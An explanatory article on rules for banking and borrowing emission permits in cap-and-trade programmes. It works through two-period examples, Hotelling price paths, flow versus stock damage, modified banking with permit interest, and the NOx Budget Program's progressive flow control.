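# Permit banking and borrowing when harm depends on a rate or on an accumulated stock

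## Permits, saving and borrowing, and two kinds of harm

A cap-and-trade system limits the total amount of a harmful activity and lets firms trade shares of that total. A government chooses a cap, say one million tonnes of a pollutant a year, and issues one million permits. A permit, which many laws call an allowance, is the right to one unit of the capped activity, in this case one tonne of emissions. After the year ends, every firm hands in a permit for each tonne it emitted. A firm with too few permits must buy more from a firm with some to spare, or pay a penalty.

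Governments have used the method against acid rain, smog and leaded petrol, and they now use it widely against greenhouse gases. The European Union has run its system since 2005. Firms there surrender permits every year for what they emitted, and most permits are sold at auction, according to the World Bank factsheet *ETS EU*. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP) survey *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026) lists 41 emissions trading systems in force, covering 26% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Some have no absolute cap yet; China plans to introduce one in its national system by 2027.

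Permits usually carry a date, so every such system needs a rule on whether a firm can keep this year's permit for next year, or use next year's permit now. The rule affects when firms pollute, and for some pollutants the timing matters a good deal.

### Trade within a single period

The economist John Dales sketched a permit market for water pollution in 1968. In the scheme, which Tom Tietenberg quotes in *Editor's Introduction*, a government would limit the waste entering a region's waters to *x* tons a year for five years. It would sell *x* pollution rights and require dischargers to hold one for each ton they discharge in a year. Because *x* is less than the current discharge, the rights would have a positive price. Anyone could buy them, including clean-water groups that meant to leave them unused.

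Economists had long wanted a tax on each unit of pollution, while officials preferred legal limits on what each polluter could emit. Dales's proposal fixed the quantity of pollution, as officials preferred, but also led to a price on each unit, as economists wanted.

The cap fixes total emissions, and trading lowers the cost of meeting it when firms differ in marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of cutting one more unit of the capped activity. Suppose firm A can cut its next tonne for $20 and firm B can cut its next tonne for $80. If permits trade at $50, A gains $30 by cutting a tonne and selling the permit it no longer needs. B saves $30 by buying that permit instead of cutting a tonne itself. Total emissions are unchanged, and the two firms together have saved $60.

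A and B will keep trading until their marginal costs are equal to each other and to the permit price. As A cuts more, it uses up its cheap options and its next tonne costs more, while B, which is cutting less, drops its most expensive measures first, so its marginal cost falls. Once trading stops, no other division of the same total would be cheaper, because moving a tonne of cutting from one firm to the other would cost at least as much as it saved. Each firm compares its own cost with the price. The regulator doesn't need to know anyone's costs for this to work, a point Tietenberg stresses in *The Evolution of Emissions Trading*.

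William Baumol and Wallace Oates proved a version of this in 1971 for a uniform tax set to meet a fixed target. Montgomery (1972) proved one for permits in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, a survey by Hasegawa and Salant (2015), gives the result in its simplest form: when each unit of pollution requires a permit and the number of permits is limited, every cost-minimising firm cuts pollution until its marginal cost of doing so equals the common permit price. That cost includes any profit the firm gives up to comply, as well as spending on equipment such as scrubbers. Tietenberg (2003) also credits Montgomery with the "rather remarkable corollary" that the initial allocation of permits does not affect which firms end up cutting pollution, although it does affect who pays.

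All of this assumes a competitive market. A firm large enough to move the permit price by buying or selling can push total costs above the minimum, and then the starting allocation matters.

The simple result also assumes that a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Montgomery also covered the case where harm depends on location. If a city wants clean air at one spot, a tonne from a nearby chimney does more harm there than a tonne from a distant one, so firms with more effect on the spot have to pay more per tonne. Some regulators have tried to handle this with trading ratios. Tietenberg reports that in the San Francisco Bay Area, the ratio for offsetting new emissions with cuts elsewhere was 1.1 to 1 for distances under two miles, 1.2 to 1 up to fifteen miles and 2 to 1 beyond that. He is critical of these ratios, which are far from those a least-cost scheme would need. But the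 idea of an exchange rate between permits that do unequal harm is sound, and it also applies when the harm depends on the date of the emissions.

### Moving permits through time

Banking means saving an unused permit for a later period. Borrowing means using a later period's permit now and giving it up later. A firm that banks emits less than its allocation today and can emit more tomorrow, and a firm that borrows does the reverse. (Either can also trade with other firms in the meantime, so the firm that saves a permit need not be the one that finally uses it.)

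Firms want this freedom for commercial reasons. A power company may find it convenient to install large equipment this year that cuts its emissions well below what the rules require. Banking lets it keep or sell the permits this frees. Another company may prefer to wait because it expects a cheaper technology in three years. ICAP's *Flexibility Provisions* adds that bad weather and business cycles may make emissions harder to cut in some years than in others.

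Firms have a little of this freedom even where the law doesn't provide for it. They have to cover their emissions with permits only at the end of a compliance period, which ICAP's *Banking and Borrowing* (2023) puts at one to three years in most systems. A firm can therefore emit heavily in the spring and get the permits in the winter, which amounts to borrowing within the period. Hasegawa and Salant criticize most of the theory for treating firms as if they complied at every instant.

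The rules on banking and borrowing permits between periods vary widely. Hasegawa and Salant reproduce a table from Stephen Holland and Michael Moore that sets out the main programmes up to 2013. The American Acid Rain Program, a market in sulphur dioxide permits, allowed unlimited banking and no borrowing. RECLAIM, a market for the Los Angeles area, had no provision for either, but its overlapping permit cycles made a limited amount of both possible. The European system had no explicit borrowing provision, but in practice firms could borrow freely from the next year's permits. The Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the US House of Representatives but never became law, would have gone furthest by letting firms borrow permits dated two to five years ahead, with interest.

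The permit interest rate works like interest on money, except that the regulator credits savers and charges borrowers in extra permits each year. At a rate of zero, permits exchange one for one over time. At 10%, a firm that saves 10 permits has 11 a year later, and a firm that borrows 10 owes 11. Saving or borrowing at any rate other than zero therefore changes the total amount of pollution as well as its timing. Over the two years together, a firm that saves at 10% may emit more than its original allocation allowed, and a firm that borrows may emit less.

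The permit interest rate is easy to confuse with the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which people mark down future costs and harms against present ones. The lecture notes *Regulation Over Time* give the example of someone who values $100 today and $110 in a year equally. That person's discount rate is 10%, so a dollar next year has a present value of 1/1.10, or about 91 cents. Firms discount their costs this way when they plan. A regulator comparing a harm in ten years with a harm now also has to choose a discount rate, and the choice can greatly change the answer.

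### Flow harm and stock harm

Tietenberg warns in his *Editor's Introduction* that saving and borrowing permits could cluster emissions at one point in time, and that clustered emissions do more damage than dispersed ones. This is true of many pollutants, but whether it holds for a given one depends on its marginal damage, the harm done by one more unit.

Suppose the harm in a year is the square of that year's emissions. Emitting three units in each of two years does 9 + 9 = 18 units of harm. Emitting five units in one year and one in the other does 25 + 1 = 26, although the total is still six. The uneven split does more harm because marginal damage rises with emissions, so the fifth unit in a year does more harm than the first. If every unit did the same harm, how firms split the six units between the two years would not matter, apart from discounting.

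That example assumes that each year's harm depends only on that year's emissions. Economists write this kind of harm, called flow harm, as D(E), where E is the amount emitted per unit of time and D is the resulting damage. Phaneuf and Requate (2023) use noise as the example in their textbook chapter *Accumulating Pollutants*. A neighbour's loud party is a nuisance only while it lasts, and it does not add to the noise of later parties.

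Carbon dioxide is different. What a car emitted last year is mostly still in the air, and the warming depends on how much has built up. The harm is then D(S), where S is the stock: the amount that has accumulated, less what has decayed. Each year the stock changes by

change in S = E − γS,

where γ is the decay rate, the share of the stock that disappears in a year. With a decay rate of 10%, a release of 100 tonnes leaves 90 tonnes after one year, 81 after two and about 35 after ten.

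A stock can keep growing while emissions fall. If the stock is 500 tonnes and a tenth of it decays each year, 50 tonnes decay this year. If emissions drop from 90 tonnes last year to 80 this year, the stock still rises by 30 tonnes, and harm that depends on the stock gets worse.

Pollutants range from pure flow to pure stock, depending on how much persists from one period to the next. *Regulation Over Time* uses a persistence rate, which is one minus the decay rate. At a rate of zero, the pollutant vanishes before the next period and only the current flow matters, while at a rate of one it never decays. A single pollutant can also cause both kinds of harm. Sulphur dioxide, for example, can irritate the lungs on the day of its release and acidify a lake over many years. Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for the Control of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, model a pollutant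 that does both kinds of damage at once.

A stock may do harm in every year it exists, or only its final total may matter, regardless of timing. The second is a special case of stock harm called cumulative harm. Suppose a pollutant never decays, and compare emitting 80 tonnes in the first period and 40 in the second with emitting 40 and then 80. Both histories end with a stock of 120 tonnes, but after the first period the stock is 80 tonnes in one and 40 in the other. If the stock does harm throughout, the history with higher early emissions is worse. If only the final total counts, the two are equally bad. The timing of emissions can therefore matter even when a pollutant accumulates. Carbon dioxide accumulates, for example, but a warmer world in 2040 is a harm in 2040, whatever the total is in 2100.

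The early theory largely worked with the cumulative case. In a 1985 book that Hasegawa and Salant call pioneering, Tietenberg asked how to keep cumulative emissions under a fixed target at the least discounted cost. He saw that permits under such a limit are, like oil in the ground, "an exhaustible resource; once used, they are withdrawn from circulation". He treated the market itself informally, leaving open whether the government should issue all the permits at the start or a few at a time, and whether firms should be able to borrow if permits were issued gradually. Full models of a permit market over time followed from 1996, when Mark Cronshaw and Jamie Kruse worked out the case with banking and Jonathan Rubin added borrowing. They mainly studied how permit prices change over time when firms can shift permits between dates. They too took the cumulative target as given and left out the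 damage function.

### A two-period example

A two-period example illustrates the designer's problem. In each period, marginal abatement cost is 100 − E, where E is that period's emissions. Without a cap, firms would emit 100, since even the first cut would cost them a little and gain them nothing. Holding emissions to 90 raises the marginal cost to 10, and each further cut costs more than the last. The total cost of holding emissions to E is the sum of these marginal costs, (100 − E)²/2, which is 50 when E is 90.

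The government issues 60 permits for each period, 120 in all. Everyone discounts the second period by a factor of 1.25, so a cost of 125 in the second period weighs as much as a cost of 100 in the first. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the periods would be about four and a half years apart. Costs are the same in both periods, and everyone knows them in advance. Real costs change and are uncertain, but leaving that out at first makes the basic mechanism easier to see.

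Without banking or borrowing, firms can emit at most 60 in each period. With both, they choose first-period emissions E₁, and second-period emissions can be as high as

E₂ = 60 + (1 + r)(60 − E₁),

where r is the permit interest rate from one period to the next. If firms bank 10 permits at r = 0, they emit 50 and then 70. At r = 0.1 they emit 50 and then 71. If they borrow 10 permits at that same rate, they emit 70 and then 49.

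The set-up does not yet specify the kind of harm. The same 120 permits could cover noise, a gas that lingers for a century, or a poison for which only the final total matters, and there is no reason to expect one value of r to suit them all. The designer therefore has to decide at what rate, if any, a permit today should exchange for a permit tomorrow. Permits could expire at the end of their own period, exchange one for one, or exchange at a rate that favours either savers or borrowers.

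## Predicting what firms do with permits they can save or borrow

Suppose for now that permits exchange one for one over time, so the permit interest rate r is zero, and that firms may save or borrow without limit. To predict what they will do in the two-period example, we can start from the emissions they would choose if they could do neither, and then look for a profitable trade.

### Why the price rises at the rate of interest

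If firms get 60 permits in each period and can't bank or borrow them, they emit 60 in each. Their marginal abatement cost and the permit price are then both 100 − 60 = $40 in each period. If one firm could borrow, it could take a permit from its second-period allocation, sell it in the first period for $40 and lend out the money, which would grow to $50 by the second period. It could then buy a replacement permit for $40 and keep $10.

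Every other firm can do the same. Their sales lower the price in the first period and their purchases raise it in the second, so the profit on each permit shrinks until it disappears when the second-period price is 1.25 times the first-period price.

The opposite trade works when the price rises too fast. If the government issued 80 permits and then 40, and firms could not save them, the price would be 20 and then 60. Anyone who bought a permit at $20 and held it would give up $5 of interest, so the permit would have cost $25 by the time it sold for $60. Purchases like this raise the first price and lower the second, again until the ratio is 1.25. A permit pays no dividend, so a rising price is the only reward for holding one, and the only price path that leaves nothing to gain from either trade is

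p₂ = 1.25 p₁.

Over many years, this means the price grows at the market rate of interest. Economists call this a Hotelling path, after Harold Hotelling, who worked out the pricing of exhaustible resources in 1931. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now and invest the money, or leave the barrel in the ground, and both choices pay equally well only if the profit on a barrel rises at the rate of interest. Permits are a simpler case than oil because they cost nothing to extract. Ellerman and Montero apply Hotelling's theory to the American market in sulphur dioxide permits in *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*.

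Newell, Pizer and Zhang (2003), in *Managing Permit Markets to Stabilize Prices*, write a more general form of the condition that allows for permit interest: (1 + r)p₂ = 1.25p₁. They also point out that the condition fixes only the ratio between prices, so a price of zero in every period would also satisfy it.

The total number of permits determines the price level. In the example, the price equals the amount that firms cut, since both are 100 − E. Uncontrolled emissions over the two periods would be 200 and there are 120 permits, so firms must cut 80 in all, and p₁ + p₂ = 80. With p₂ = 1.25p₁, the prices are 35.6 and 44.4. Emissions are therefore 64.4 in the first period and 55.6 in the second, so firms borrow 4.4 permits. Newell and colleagues also describe firms borrowing early and repaying later under any constant cap with one-for-one exchange, because delaying a cost lowers its present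 value.

The result also follows from a single firm's plan. In Lappi's *Emissions trading, non-compliance and bankable permits*, a firm chooses its emissions and permit trades continuously up to a final date. The present value of a banked permit stays constant throughout the plan, so the firm's marginal abatement cost must rise at the interest rate.

Lappi also shows that the rising price can lead firms to under-report their emissions. Firms in the model report their own emissions and risk a fine if an audit catches them under-reporting. A firm reports honestly as long as the expected fine for the first hidden tonne is at least as high as the permit price. If the fine stays the same while the price rises, an initially honest firm may start hiding emissions, and it then hides more over time.

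### The cheapest way to meet a cumulative cap

Firms A and B traded until shifting cuts between them could no longer save money, and the same reasoning applies to shifting cuts between two periods. If firms move one tonne of cutting from the second period to the first, they pay p₁ now and save p₂ later, which is worth p₂/1.25 today. On the Hotelling path these amounts are equal. Any larger shift loses money, because each extra tonne cut in the first period costs more than the last, and each tonne no longer cut in the second saves less than the last.

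In the example, emitting 60 and then 60 costs 800 in each period, or 800 + 800/1.25 = 1,440 in present value. Emitting 64.4 and then 55.6 costs about 632 + 988/1.25 = 1,422, a saving of a little over 1%, which is not a strong case for borrowing. But if the government issues 80 permits and then 40, abatement costs 1,640 when firms can't move permits and 1,422 when they can, a saving of 13%. Moving permits saves more when the yearly caps are far from the cheapest schedule.

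Rubin (1996) proved the general result in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*. Hasegawa and Salant explain that a firm in this model may let its permit account go negative if it makes up the shortfall by the final date. The price then rises at the rate of interest, and the market meets the cumulative cap at the lowest discounted abatement cost. The proof covers only abatement costs, so it doesn't show whether society is better off with 64.4 units of emissions now than with 60. That depends on the harm the emissions do.

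### Banking without borrowing

Most programmes allow banking but not borrowing. Anyone can buy a permit and hold it, so the price can't be expected to rise faster than the interest rate. But nobody can sell a permit that the government has yet to issue, so when firms would like to borrow, the price may rise more slowly than the interest rate or even fall.

Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse (1996), in *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking*, showed that firms in a competitive market are willing to bank permits if the permit price rises at the rate of interest, and don't bank if it rises more slowly. The table applies this rule to three ways of issuing the same 120 permits, with banking allowed and borrowing banned.

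| Permits issued | Emissions | Permit prices | Discounted abatement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, then 60 | 60, then 60 | 40, then 40 | 1,440 |
| 80, then 40 | 64.4, then 55.6 | 35.6, then 44.4 | 1,422 |
| 40, then 80 | 40, then 80 | 60, then 20 | 1,960 |

When the government issues 80 permits and then 40, firms bank 15.6 and emit the same amounts as if they had borrowed 4.4 under equal caps. The ban on borrowing has no effect because firms don't want to borrow. When the government issues 40 and then 80, firms want to borrow 24.4 permits but can't. The price falls by two-thirds, and meeting the same cumulative cap costs 38% more.

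Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse found that a market with banking meets its targets at the lowest total cost. Hasegawa and Salant object that this result compares the market only with an ideal planner who may never let cumulative emissions exceed the permits issued so far. If 40 permits are issued first and 80 later, the lowest cost that planner could achieve is 1,960, so the market would count as efficient at that cost. A planner free to choose when emissions occur would spend 1,422. Rubin's efficiency result for a market without borrowing relies on the same restriction.

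This restriction makes sense for grain, since nobody can eat next year's harvest. But governments choose the dates on permits, and Hasegawa and Salant see no clear reason why the planner should have to accept them. If the only aim is to meet a cumulative cap cheaply, they are right, and a government that bans borrowing should issue permits early enough that firms don't need to borrow. In the example, it would issue at least 64.4 of the 120 permits in the first period. A government may also hold permits back on purpose to keep early emissions down. This costs more but delays emissions, and the value of the delay depends on the kind of harm.

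Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse caution that when a regulator limits a firm's profits, as American states did with many electric utilities, the firm may be willing to hold permits even if their price rises at less than the rate of interest. The market may then fail to reach the least-cost outcome, because firms are responding to how regulators treat permits as well as to the cost of cutting emissions.

### How a falling cap creates a bank

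The American Acid Rain Program took effect in two phases. Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 dirtiest large generating units, along with others that joined voluntarily. Phase II began in 2000, set stricter limits and covered more than 2,000 units. Firms knew the schedule in advance, and they could bank permits but not borrow them.

Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, used a simple model in which the government issues permits at a high rate until a known date and at a lower rate afterwards. Without banking, the permit price would jump on the day the cap fell. With banking, anyone could profit from that jump by buying permits the day before and selling them the day after, so firms start saving permits long before the cap falls. They cut emissions more than they have to in the first phase, which raises the price early on,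 and use the saved permits to emit more than the lower cap in the second phase.

The bank of saved permits grows until the cap falls, then shrinks. The price rises at the rate of interest until the bank runs out, which happens when the price reaches the level that the lower yearly issue of permits would support by itself. After that, the price stays flat if nothing else changes, or rises more slowly than interest if demand for electricity keeps growing.

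For example, suppose that marginal abatement cost is 100 − E in every year, where E is annual emissions, the interest rate is 5% (compounded continuously), and the cap is 80 a year for five years and 40 a year after that. Without banking, the price would jump from 20 to 60 at the end of the fifth year. With banking, it starts at 31.7 and rises to 40.7 by the time the cap falls and to 60 after 12.8 years. The bank peaks at 80 permits, a fifth of the 400 that the government has issued by then.

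The date comes from a formula that Schennach derives for this case. If i is the interest rate and τ is the number of years until the bank runs out, then

iτ − (1 − e^(−iτ)) = i × 200/60.

Here 200 is the number of extra permits in the first phase, 40 a year for five years, and 60 is the yearly cut that the final cap requires. The left side increases with τ, so more extra permits make the bank last longer, while a stricter final cap makes it run out sooner if the number of extra permits stays the same.

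The formula contains only the total number of extra permits, so it doesn't matter how the government spreads them over the first phase, as long as the bank never runs out of permits. According to Hasegawa and Salant, any two schedules produce the same prices and emissions if they issue the same number of permits by the end of the phase and have always issued enough to cover emissions so far.

### What makes the bank larger or smaller

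The next table uses Schennach's method to show how the bank changes when one condition in the five-year example changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Starting price | Starting emissions | Largest bank | Bank runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 68.3 | 80 | 12.8 years |
| Discount rate of 10%, not 5% | 23.3 | 76.7 | 51 | 9.4 years |
| Uncontrolled emissions grow by 1 a year | 36.4 | 63.6 | 94 | 14.3 years |
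| Marginal abatement cost 10 lower from the start | 24.7 | 65.3 | 90 | 14.1 years |
| Marginal abatement cost 10 lower after five years, as firms expect | 27.4 | 72.6 | 55 | 12.1 years |

A higher discount rate makes savings in the second phase worth less today, so firms make smaller early cuts. Permit prices start lower, and the bank is smaller and empties sooner. Ellerman and Montero found the same pattern when they simulated the Acid Rain Program at discount rates of 3%, 6% and 9%.

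Growing demand has the opposite effect. If uncontrolled emissions will rise, permits will be scarcer later, so firms save more now. The price rises before the growth begins. The bank lasts longer in this example, but Schennach shows that growth can also make it run out sooner, because the extra demand uses up the saved permits faster.

The effect of falling abatement costs depends on when they fall. In the 1990s the deregulation of American railways made it cheaper to ship very low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin, mostly in Wyoming. Schennach treats this as a permanent cut in emissions that costs the power companies nothing. If the cut comes immediately, firms emit less at the start and bank more permits. If they expect it in five years, they have less reason to save, so they emit more now and bank less. The permit price falls immediately in both cases, so a price drop alone doesn't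 show whether early emissions will rise or fall.

The size of the first effect depends on the programme. In one set of simulations, Ellerman and Montero lowered the Acid Rain Program's uncontrolled emissions by 20% in both phases. The first-year permit price halved, from $107 to $54 a ton, but the number of permits banked that year barely changed, from 2.09 million to 2.15 million. The size of the bank depends mainly on the difference in cost between the two phases, and the lower emissions reduced costs in both by about the same amount.

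All these figures assume that firms know the future. In practice, firms work from forecasts and revise them, so the permit price moves when news arrives, even if the event is years away. If the government announces today that it will discourage coal from 2030, the permit price falls today.

Uncertainty also makes firms a little more cautious, so early emissions are slightly lower than they would be if everyone knew the future. A bank can absorb any number of surplus permits but can supply only those it holds, so once it is empty, unexpectedly high demand raises the price more than unexpectedly low demand would reduce it. Firms should expect the price to rise at less than the rate of interest over any period when the bank might run out. Schennach shows that they will still save permits, because whoever holds one when a shortage comes can sell it at the high price.

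### Borrowing between settlement dates

When the law bans borrowing, firms can still borrow within a compliance period, and this can undo the ban's effect on emissions. Suppose the regulator in the two-period example bans borrowing but collects permits only once, after the second period. Firms will then emit 64.4 in the first period and 55.6 in the second, whether the regulator issues 60 permits in each period or 40 and then 80.

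Hasegawa and Salant (2014), in *Cap-and-Trade Programs under Delayed Compliance*, report that firms settle annually in the Acid Rain Program and the European system, and over three-year periods in California and in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market among north-eastern American states. They argue that between settlement dates the permit price must rise at exactly the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, every holder would want to sell immediately, lend out the money and buy permits back just before the deadline, but no one would be willing to buy.

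With yearly settlement and unchanging conditions, the permit price would rise at the rate of interest until each deadline and then drop back. This contradicts Schennach's model, which predicts a flat price after the bank has run out. Hasegawa and Salant compare the pattern to the price of grain, which rises after each harvest to reward storage and collapses when the next harvest comes in.

This difference is often harmless. Holland and Moore proved that the timing of settlement has no effect on prices or emissions if the current price always equals the present value of the prices that firms expect later. This condition holds if firms always have enough permits to cover their emissions to date. It may fail when the government adds permits partway through a period, as most programmes do, through auctions or through a reserve that it sells from when the price hits a ceiling.

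Hasegawa and Salant give an example in which the government holds permits in reserve. An economist who assumes that firms cover their emissions continuously predicts that the price will reach a $25 ceiling in the fourth quarter of a three-year period and stay there while the government sells a few reserve permits at a time. But firms can wait until the end of the period, so the price starts lower and doesn't reach the ceiling until the seventh quarter. Buyers know the price will keep rising, so they buy the entire reserve at once, and the price rises above the ceiling. Something similar happened in March 2014, when RGGI first used its reserve. The year's entire reserve of 5 million permits sold in a single auction, and speculators bought 55% of the permits sold there, up from 22% in earlier auctions.

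A regulator can strengthen a ban on borrowing by settling accounts more often or by requiring part of the permits early. In California, firms have three years to settle in full, but each year they must hand in permits for 30% of their emissions.

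## Setting the exchange rate when harm depends on the current rate

Firms that can borrow permits one for one emit 64.4 units in the first period and 55.6 in the second, because that is the cheapest way to stay within 120. Whether this split is also good for everyone else depends on the harm, which the example has so far left out. Suppose the pollutant does flow harm, as noise does, and that marginal damage in dollars is two-thirds of the period's emissions, so that one more unit does $40 of harm when firms emit 60. Adding up the harm of every unit gives total damage of E²/3 in a period with emissions E, or $1,200 at 60 units.

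### The best path and the cheapest path

Flow harm doesn't carry over, so the government can work out the best level of emissions for each period separately. Emissions should rise until one more unit does as much harm as it would cost to avoid:

100 − E = (2/3)E.

This gives 60 units, where both sides equal $40. The second period has the same costs and damage curve, so 60 is best there too. Discounting doesn't change this, because it reduces the cost and the harm of a second-period unit by the same proportion.

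Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable Permits for the Control of Environmental Pollution*, compared the emissions path that firms choose with the one that is best for society. In their model everyone knows the future, and firms have a fixed number of permits that they can trade, save and borrow freely. Harm depends on the current rate of emissions, and each extra unit does at least as much harm as the one before. The permit price rises at the rate of interest, as Rubin had already shown. But if neither costs nor damage change over time, the best level of emissions is constant, and so is the price that would bring it about. The rising price therefore leads firms to delay cuts, and Kling and Rubin concluded that "in many cases" they will produce and pollute too much in early periods and too little in later ones.

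In the example, the two paths compare as follows.

| | 60, then 60 | 64.4, then 55.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted abatement cost | 1,440.0 | 1,422.2 | −17.8 |
| Discounted damage | 2,160.0 | 2,207.4 | +47.4 |
| Total | 3,600.0 | 3,629.6 | +29.6 |

Firms save $17.8 by borrowing, and the people who live with the pollution lose $47.4. Borrowing still makes sense for the firms because the permit price reflects how scarce permits are over the two periods together, and a firm that moves a unit from one period to the other pays nothing for the extra harm.

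The net loss is less than 1% of the total, and free exchange is still far better than no cap, which would cause $6,000 of discounted damage. But the loss grows quickly with the time between the periods. If the periods were about 28 years apart, at 5% interest, the price would have to quadruple from the first to the second. Firms would emit 84 in the first period and 36 in the second, and the loss would be $600, or 24% of the lowest possible total.

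Hasegawa and Salant report Kling and Rubin's more worrying suggestion that a programme with free exchange could leave society worse off than no regulation. This can't happen in the two-period example, but over fifty years at 5% interest a Hotelling price rises more than elevenfold. Firms late in such a programme could then be paying many times more to avoid a unit than the harm it would cause.

### Early harm and bunched harm

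The extra $47.4 of damage has two causes. The first is that borrowing makes harm happen earlier. Starting from 60 units in each period, one more unit does $40 of harm in either period, but $40 of harm in the second period is worth only $32 today. Moving a unit to the first period adds $8 of damage, and firms move 4.4 units, adding $35.6 in total.

The remaining $12 or so comes from bunching units in the first period, which raises marginal damage there from $40 to $43 and lowers it to $37 in the second. Damage is convex, meaning each unit does more harm than the one before, so this part of the loss grows faster than the number of units moved. Moving twice as many units makes it four times as large.

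Suppose instead that damage is linear, so each unit does $40 of harm regardless of how many others are emitted. The best path is still 60 and 60, because marginal abatement cost is $40 there. Bunching emissions no longer does harm in itself, but bringing 4.4 units forward still costs $35.6 and saves firms only $17.8, so free exchange loses $17.8 instead of $29.6.

One-for-one exchange is justified only if an early unit and a late unit do the same harm in present value, so linear damage alone isn't enough. Cumulative harm meets this condition because the timing of emissions doesn't affect it. Flow harm meets it only if the harm per unit happens to grow at the discount rate, for example from $40 in the first period to $50 in the second.

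### Interest paid in permits

Under Kling and Rubin's remedy, "modified banking", firms can still save and borrow permits, but the regulator changes the exchange rate between periods by setting a permit interest rate above zero. With stationary costs and damage, the right rate is the discount rate, which is 25% per period in the example.

If a firm borrows a permit at 25%, sells it for $40 and lends out the money at 25% interest, it has $50 in the second period and owes 1.25 permits, which cost $50 if the price is still $40. A firm that saves a permit also breaks even, since its $40 permit becomes 1.25 permits worth $50, the same amount it would have had by selling the permit and lending the money. In the condition from Newell and colleagues, (1 + r)p₂ = 1.25p₁, the two prices are equal when r is 0.25. Equal prices mean equal emissions, so with 60 permits issued in each period, firms emit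 60 in each.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a similar rule for borrowing. A country that exceeded its limit in the first commitment period had to make up the excess in the next one, plus a further 30% of the excess. *A Tradable Permit System in an Intertemporal Economy* (Akao and Managi, 2007) treats this as borrowing with a penalty.

Modified banking works only if the government issues the right number of permits. Permit interest sets the ratio between the two prices but not their level. If the government issued 70 permits in each period, the price would stay at $30 while marginal damage was almost $47, so firms would pollute too much in both periods.

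The right number of permits also depends on when the government issues them, because permits issued early can earn interest. Issuing 60 permits in each of the two periods is equivalent to issuing 108 at the start, since firms could use 60 and save 48, which would grow to 60. If the government issued 80 in the first period, it could issue only 35 in the second, for a total of 115 instead of 120. Akao and Managi give the general rule that the number of permits issued at the start should equal the planned emissions of all periods, discounted at the permit interest rate.

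Kling and Rubin also warned that the scheme's value depends on how far damages are "linear and stationary". Hasegawa and Salant take this to mean that the marginal damage curve must have a constant slope and not shift over time. The slope matters when costs change, but hardly matters when they don't, because any fixed damage curve that rises with emissions then gives a constant best path.

Suppose everyone knows that a cheaper technology will lower marginal abatement cost to 80 − E in the second period. If every unit of emissions does $40 of harm, the best price is still $40 in both periods, and permit interest of 25% still works. If marginal damage is instead two-thirds of emissions, the best second-period level is 48 units, at a price of $32. If the government issued 60 permits in the first period and 48 in the second, at 25% interest, firms would borrow 3.6 permits from the second period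 because permits will be cheaper when they repay. Preventing this would take an interest rate of 56%. The right rate is roughly the discount rate minus the growth rate of the best permit price, so it exceeds the discount rate here because that price falls.

Kling and Rubin thought modified banking should be no harder to run than ordinary banking. That seems right for the bookkeeping, but choosing the rate is harder because, as Akao and Managi point out, the regulator has to know the best permit price and the market interest rate for every future date. They see this as an instance of the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that a government needs at least as many policy instruments as goals. A fixed number of permits can keep abatement cheap, but controlling when the harm occurs takes a permit interest rate for each period.

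They also considered letting the market set the exchange rate. A public bank would accept deposits of permits, record each balance in money at the market price, and pay ordinary interest on it. If the permit price stayed flat, a saver's permits would grow at the rate of interest, as Kling and Rubin wanted. But savers earn the market return whatever happens to the permit price, so trading does not push the price towards the right path, and bad outcomes can sustain themselves as easily as the good one.

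### When a ban does worse

With 60 permits issued in each period, a government could get the best result without an exchange rate by letting permits expire at the end of each period. Akao and Managi note that permits valid for one period are much simpler to run, as is a tax equal to current marginal damage. But banning exchange between periods fixes emissions in each period at the number of permits the government issues. The next table shows discounted abatement cost plus discounted damage for the three schedules from the earlier examples, with costs again the same in both periods.

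| Permits issued | No exchange | One-for-one exchange | Permit interest of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, then 60 | 3,600 | 3,630 | 3,600 |
| 80, then 40 | 4,200 | 3,630 | 3,607 |
| 40, then 80 | 4,200 | 3,630 | 3,607 |

Free exchange gives the same result whatever the schedule, because firms rearrange the permits themselves. It does better than a ban whenever the government's schedule of 120 permits is wrong by more than 4.4 units in each period. Permit interest does better than free exchange on all three schedules. On the uneven ones, it falls short of the best result only because the early and late permits no longer add up to the right number.

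The figures for the ban depend on how well the government can judge the best level of emissions for each period, which can change. If a large nuclear plant is due to close for repairs, coal plants will have to run more. Suppose this raises uncontrolled emissions in the second period from 100 to 120. Marginal abatement cost is then 120 − E, and the best level rises from 60 to 72. If emissions were held at 60, the last unit avoided would cost $60 and prevent $40 of harm. If only one firm were short of permits, it could buy them from others in the same period. When the whole region is short, the extra permits have to come from another period or from the government. Flow harm is therefore a reason to charge for moving permits between periods, but it justifies a ban only if the government can keep the permit schedule close to the best levels, which cost shocks make harder.

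### Flow control in the NOx market

American regulators faced this choice with nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which power plants and other large furnaces emit. On hot, sunny days these gases help form ground-level ozone, the main component of smog, which aggravates asthma and damages lungs. In 1999 a group of north-eastern states, the Ozone Transport Commission (OTC), started a permit market, the NOx Budget Program. Each permit covered one ton emitted between May and September, and firms could save unused permits for later summers.

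The harm is close to a pure flow, since one summer's smog doesn't linger until the next. According to Farrell's *The First Year of the NOX Budget*, regulators feared that a run of cool summers, when people use less air conditioning, would leave power companies with a large bank of permits. The companies might then use them all in one later summer and cause a spike in emissions. This was most likely in a hot summer, when demand for electricity is high and conditions for ozone are worst.

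The regulators' answer was a rule called progressive flow control, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran for the states. EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) explains how it worked. If the total bank was no more than 10% of the region's cap, firms could use saved permits one for one. Above that threshold, EPA calculated a ratio:

flow control ratio = 10% of the cap ÷ total banked permits.

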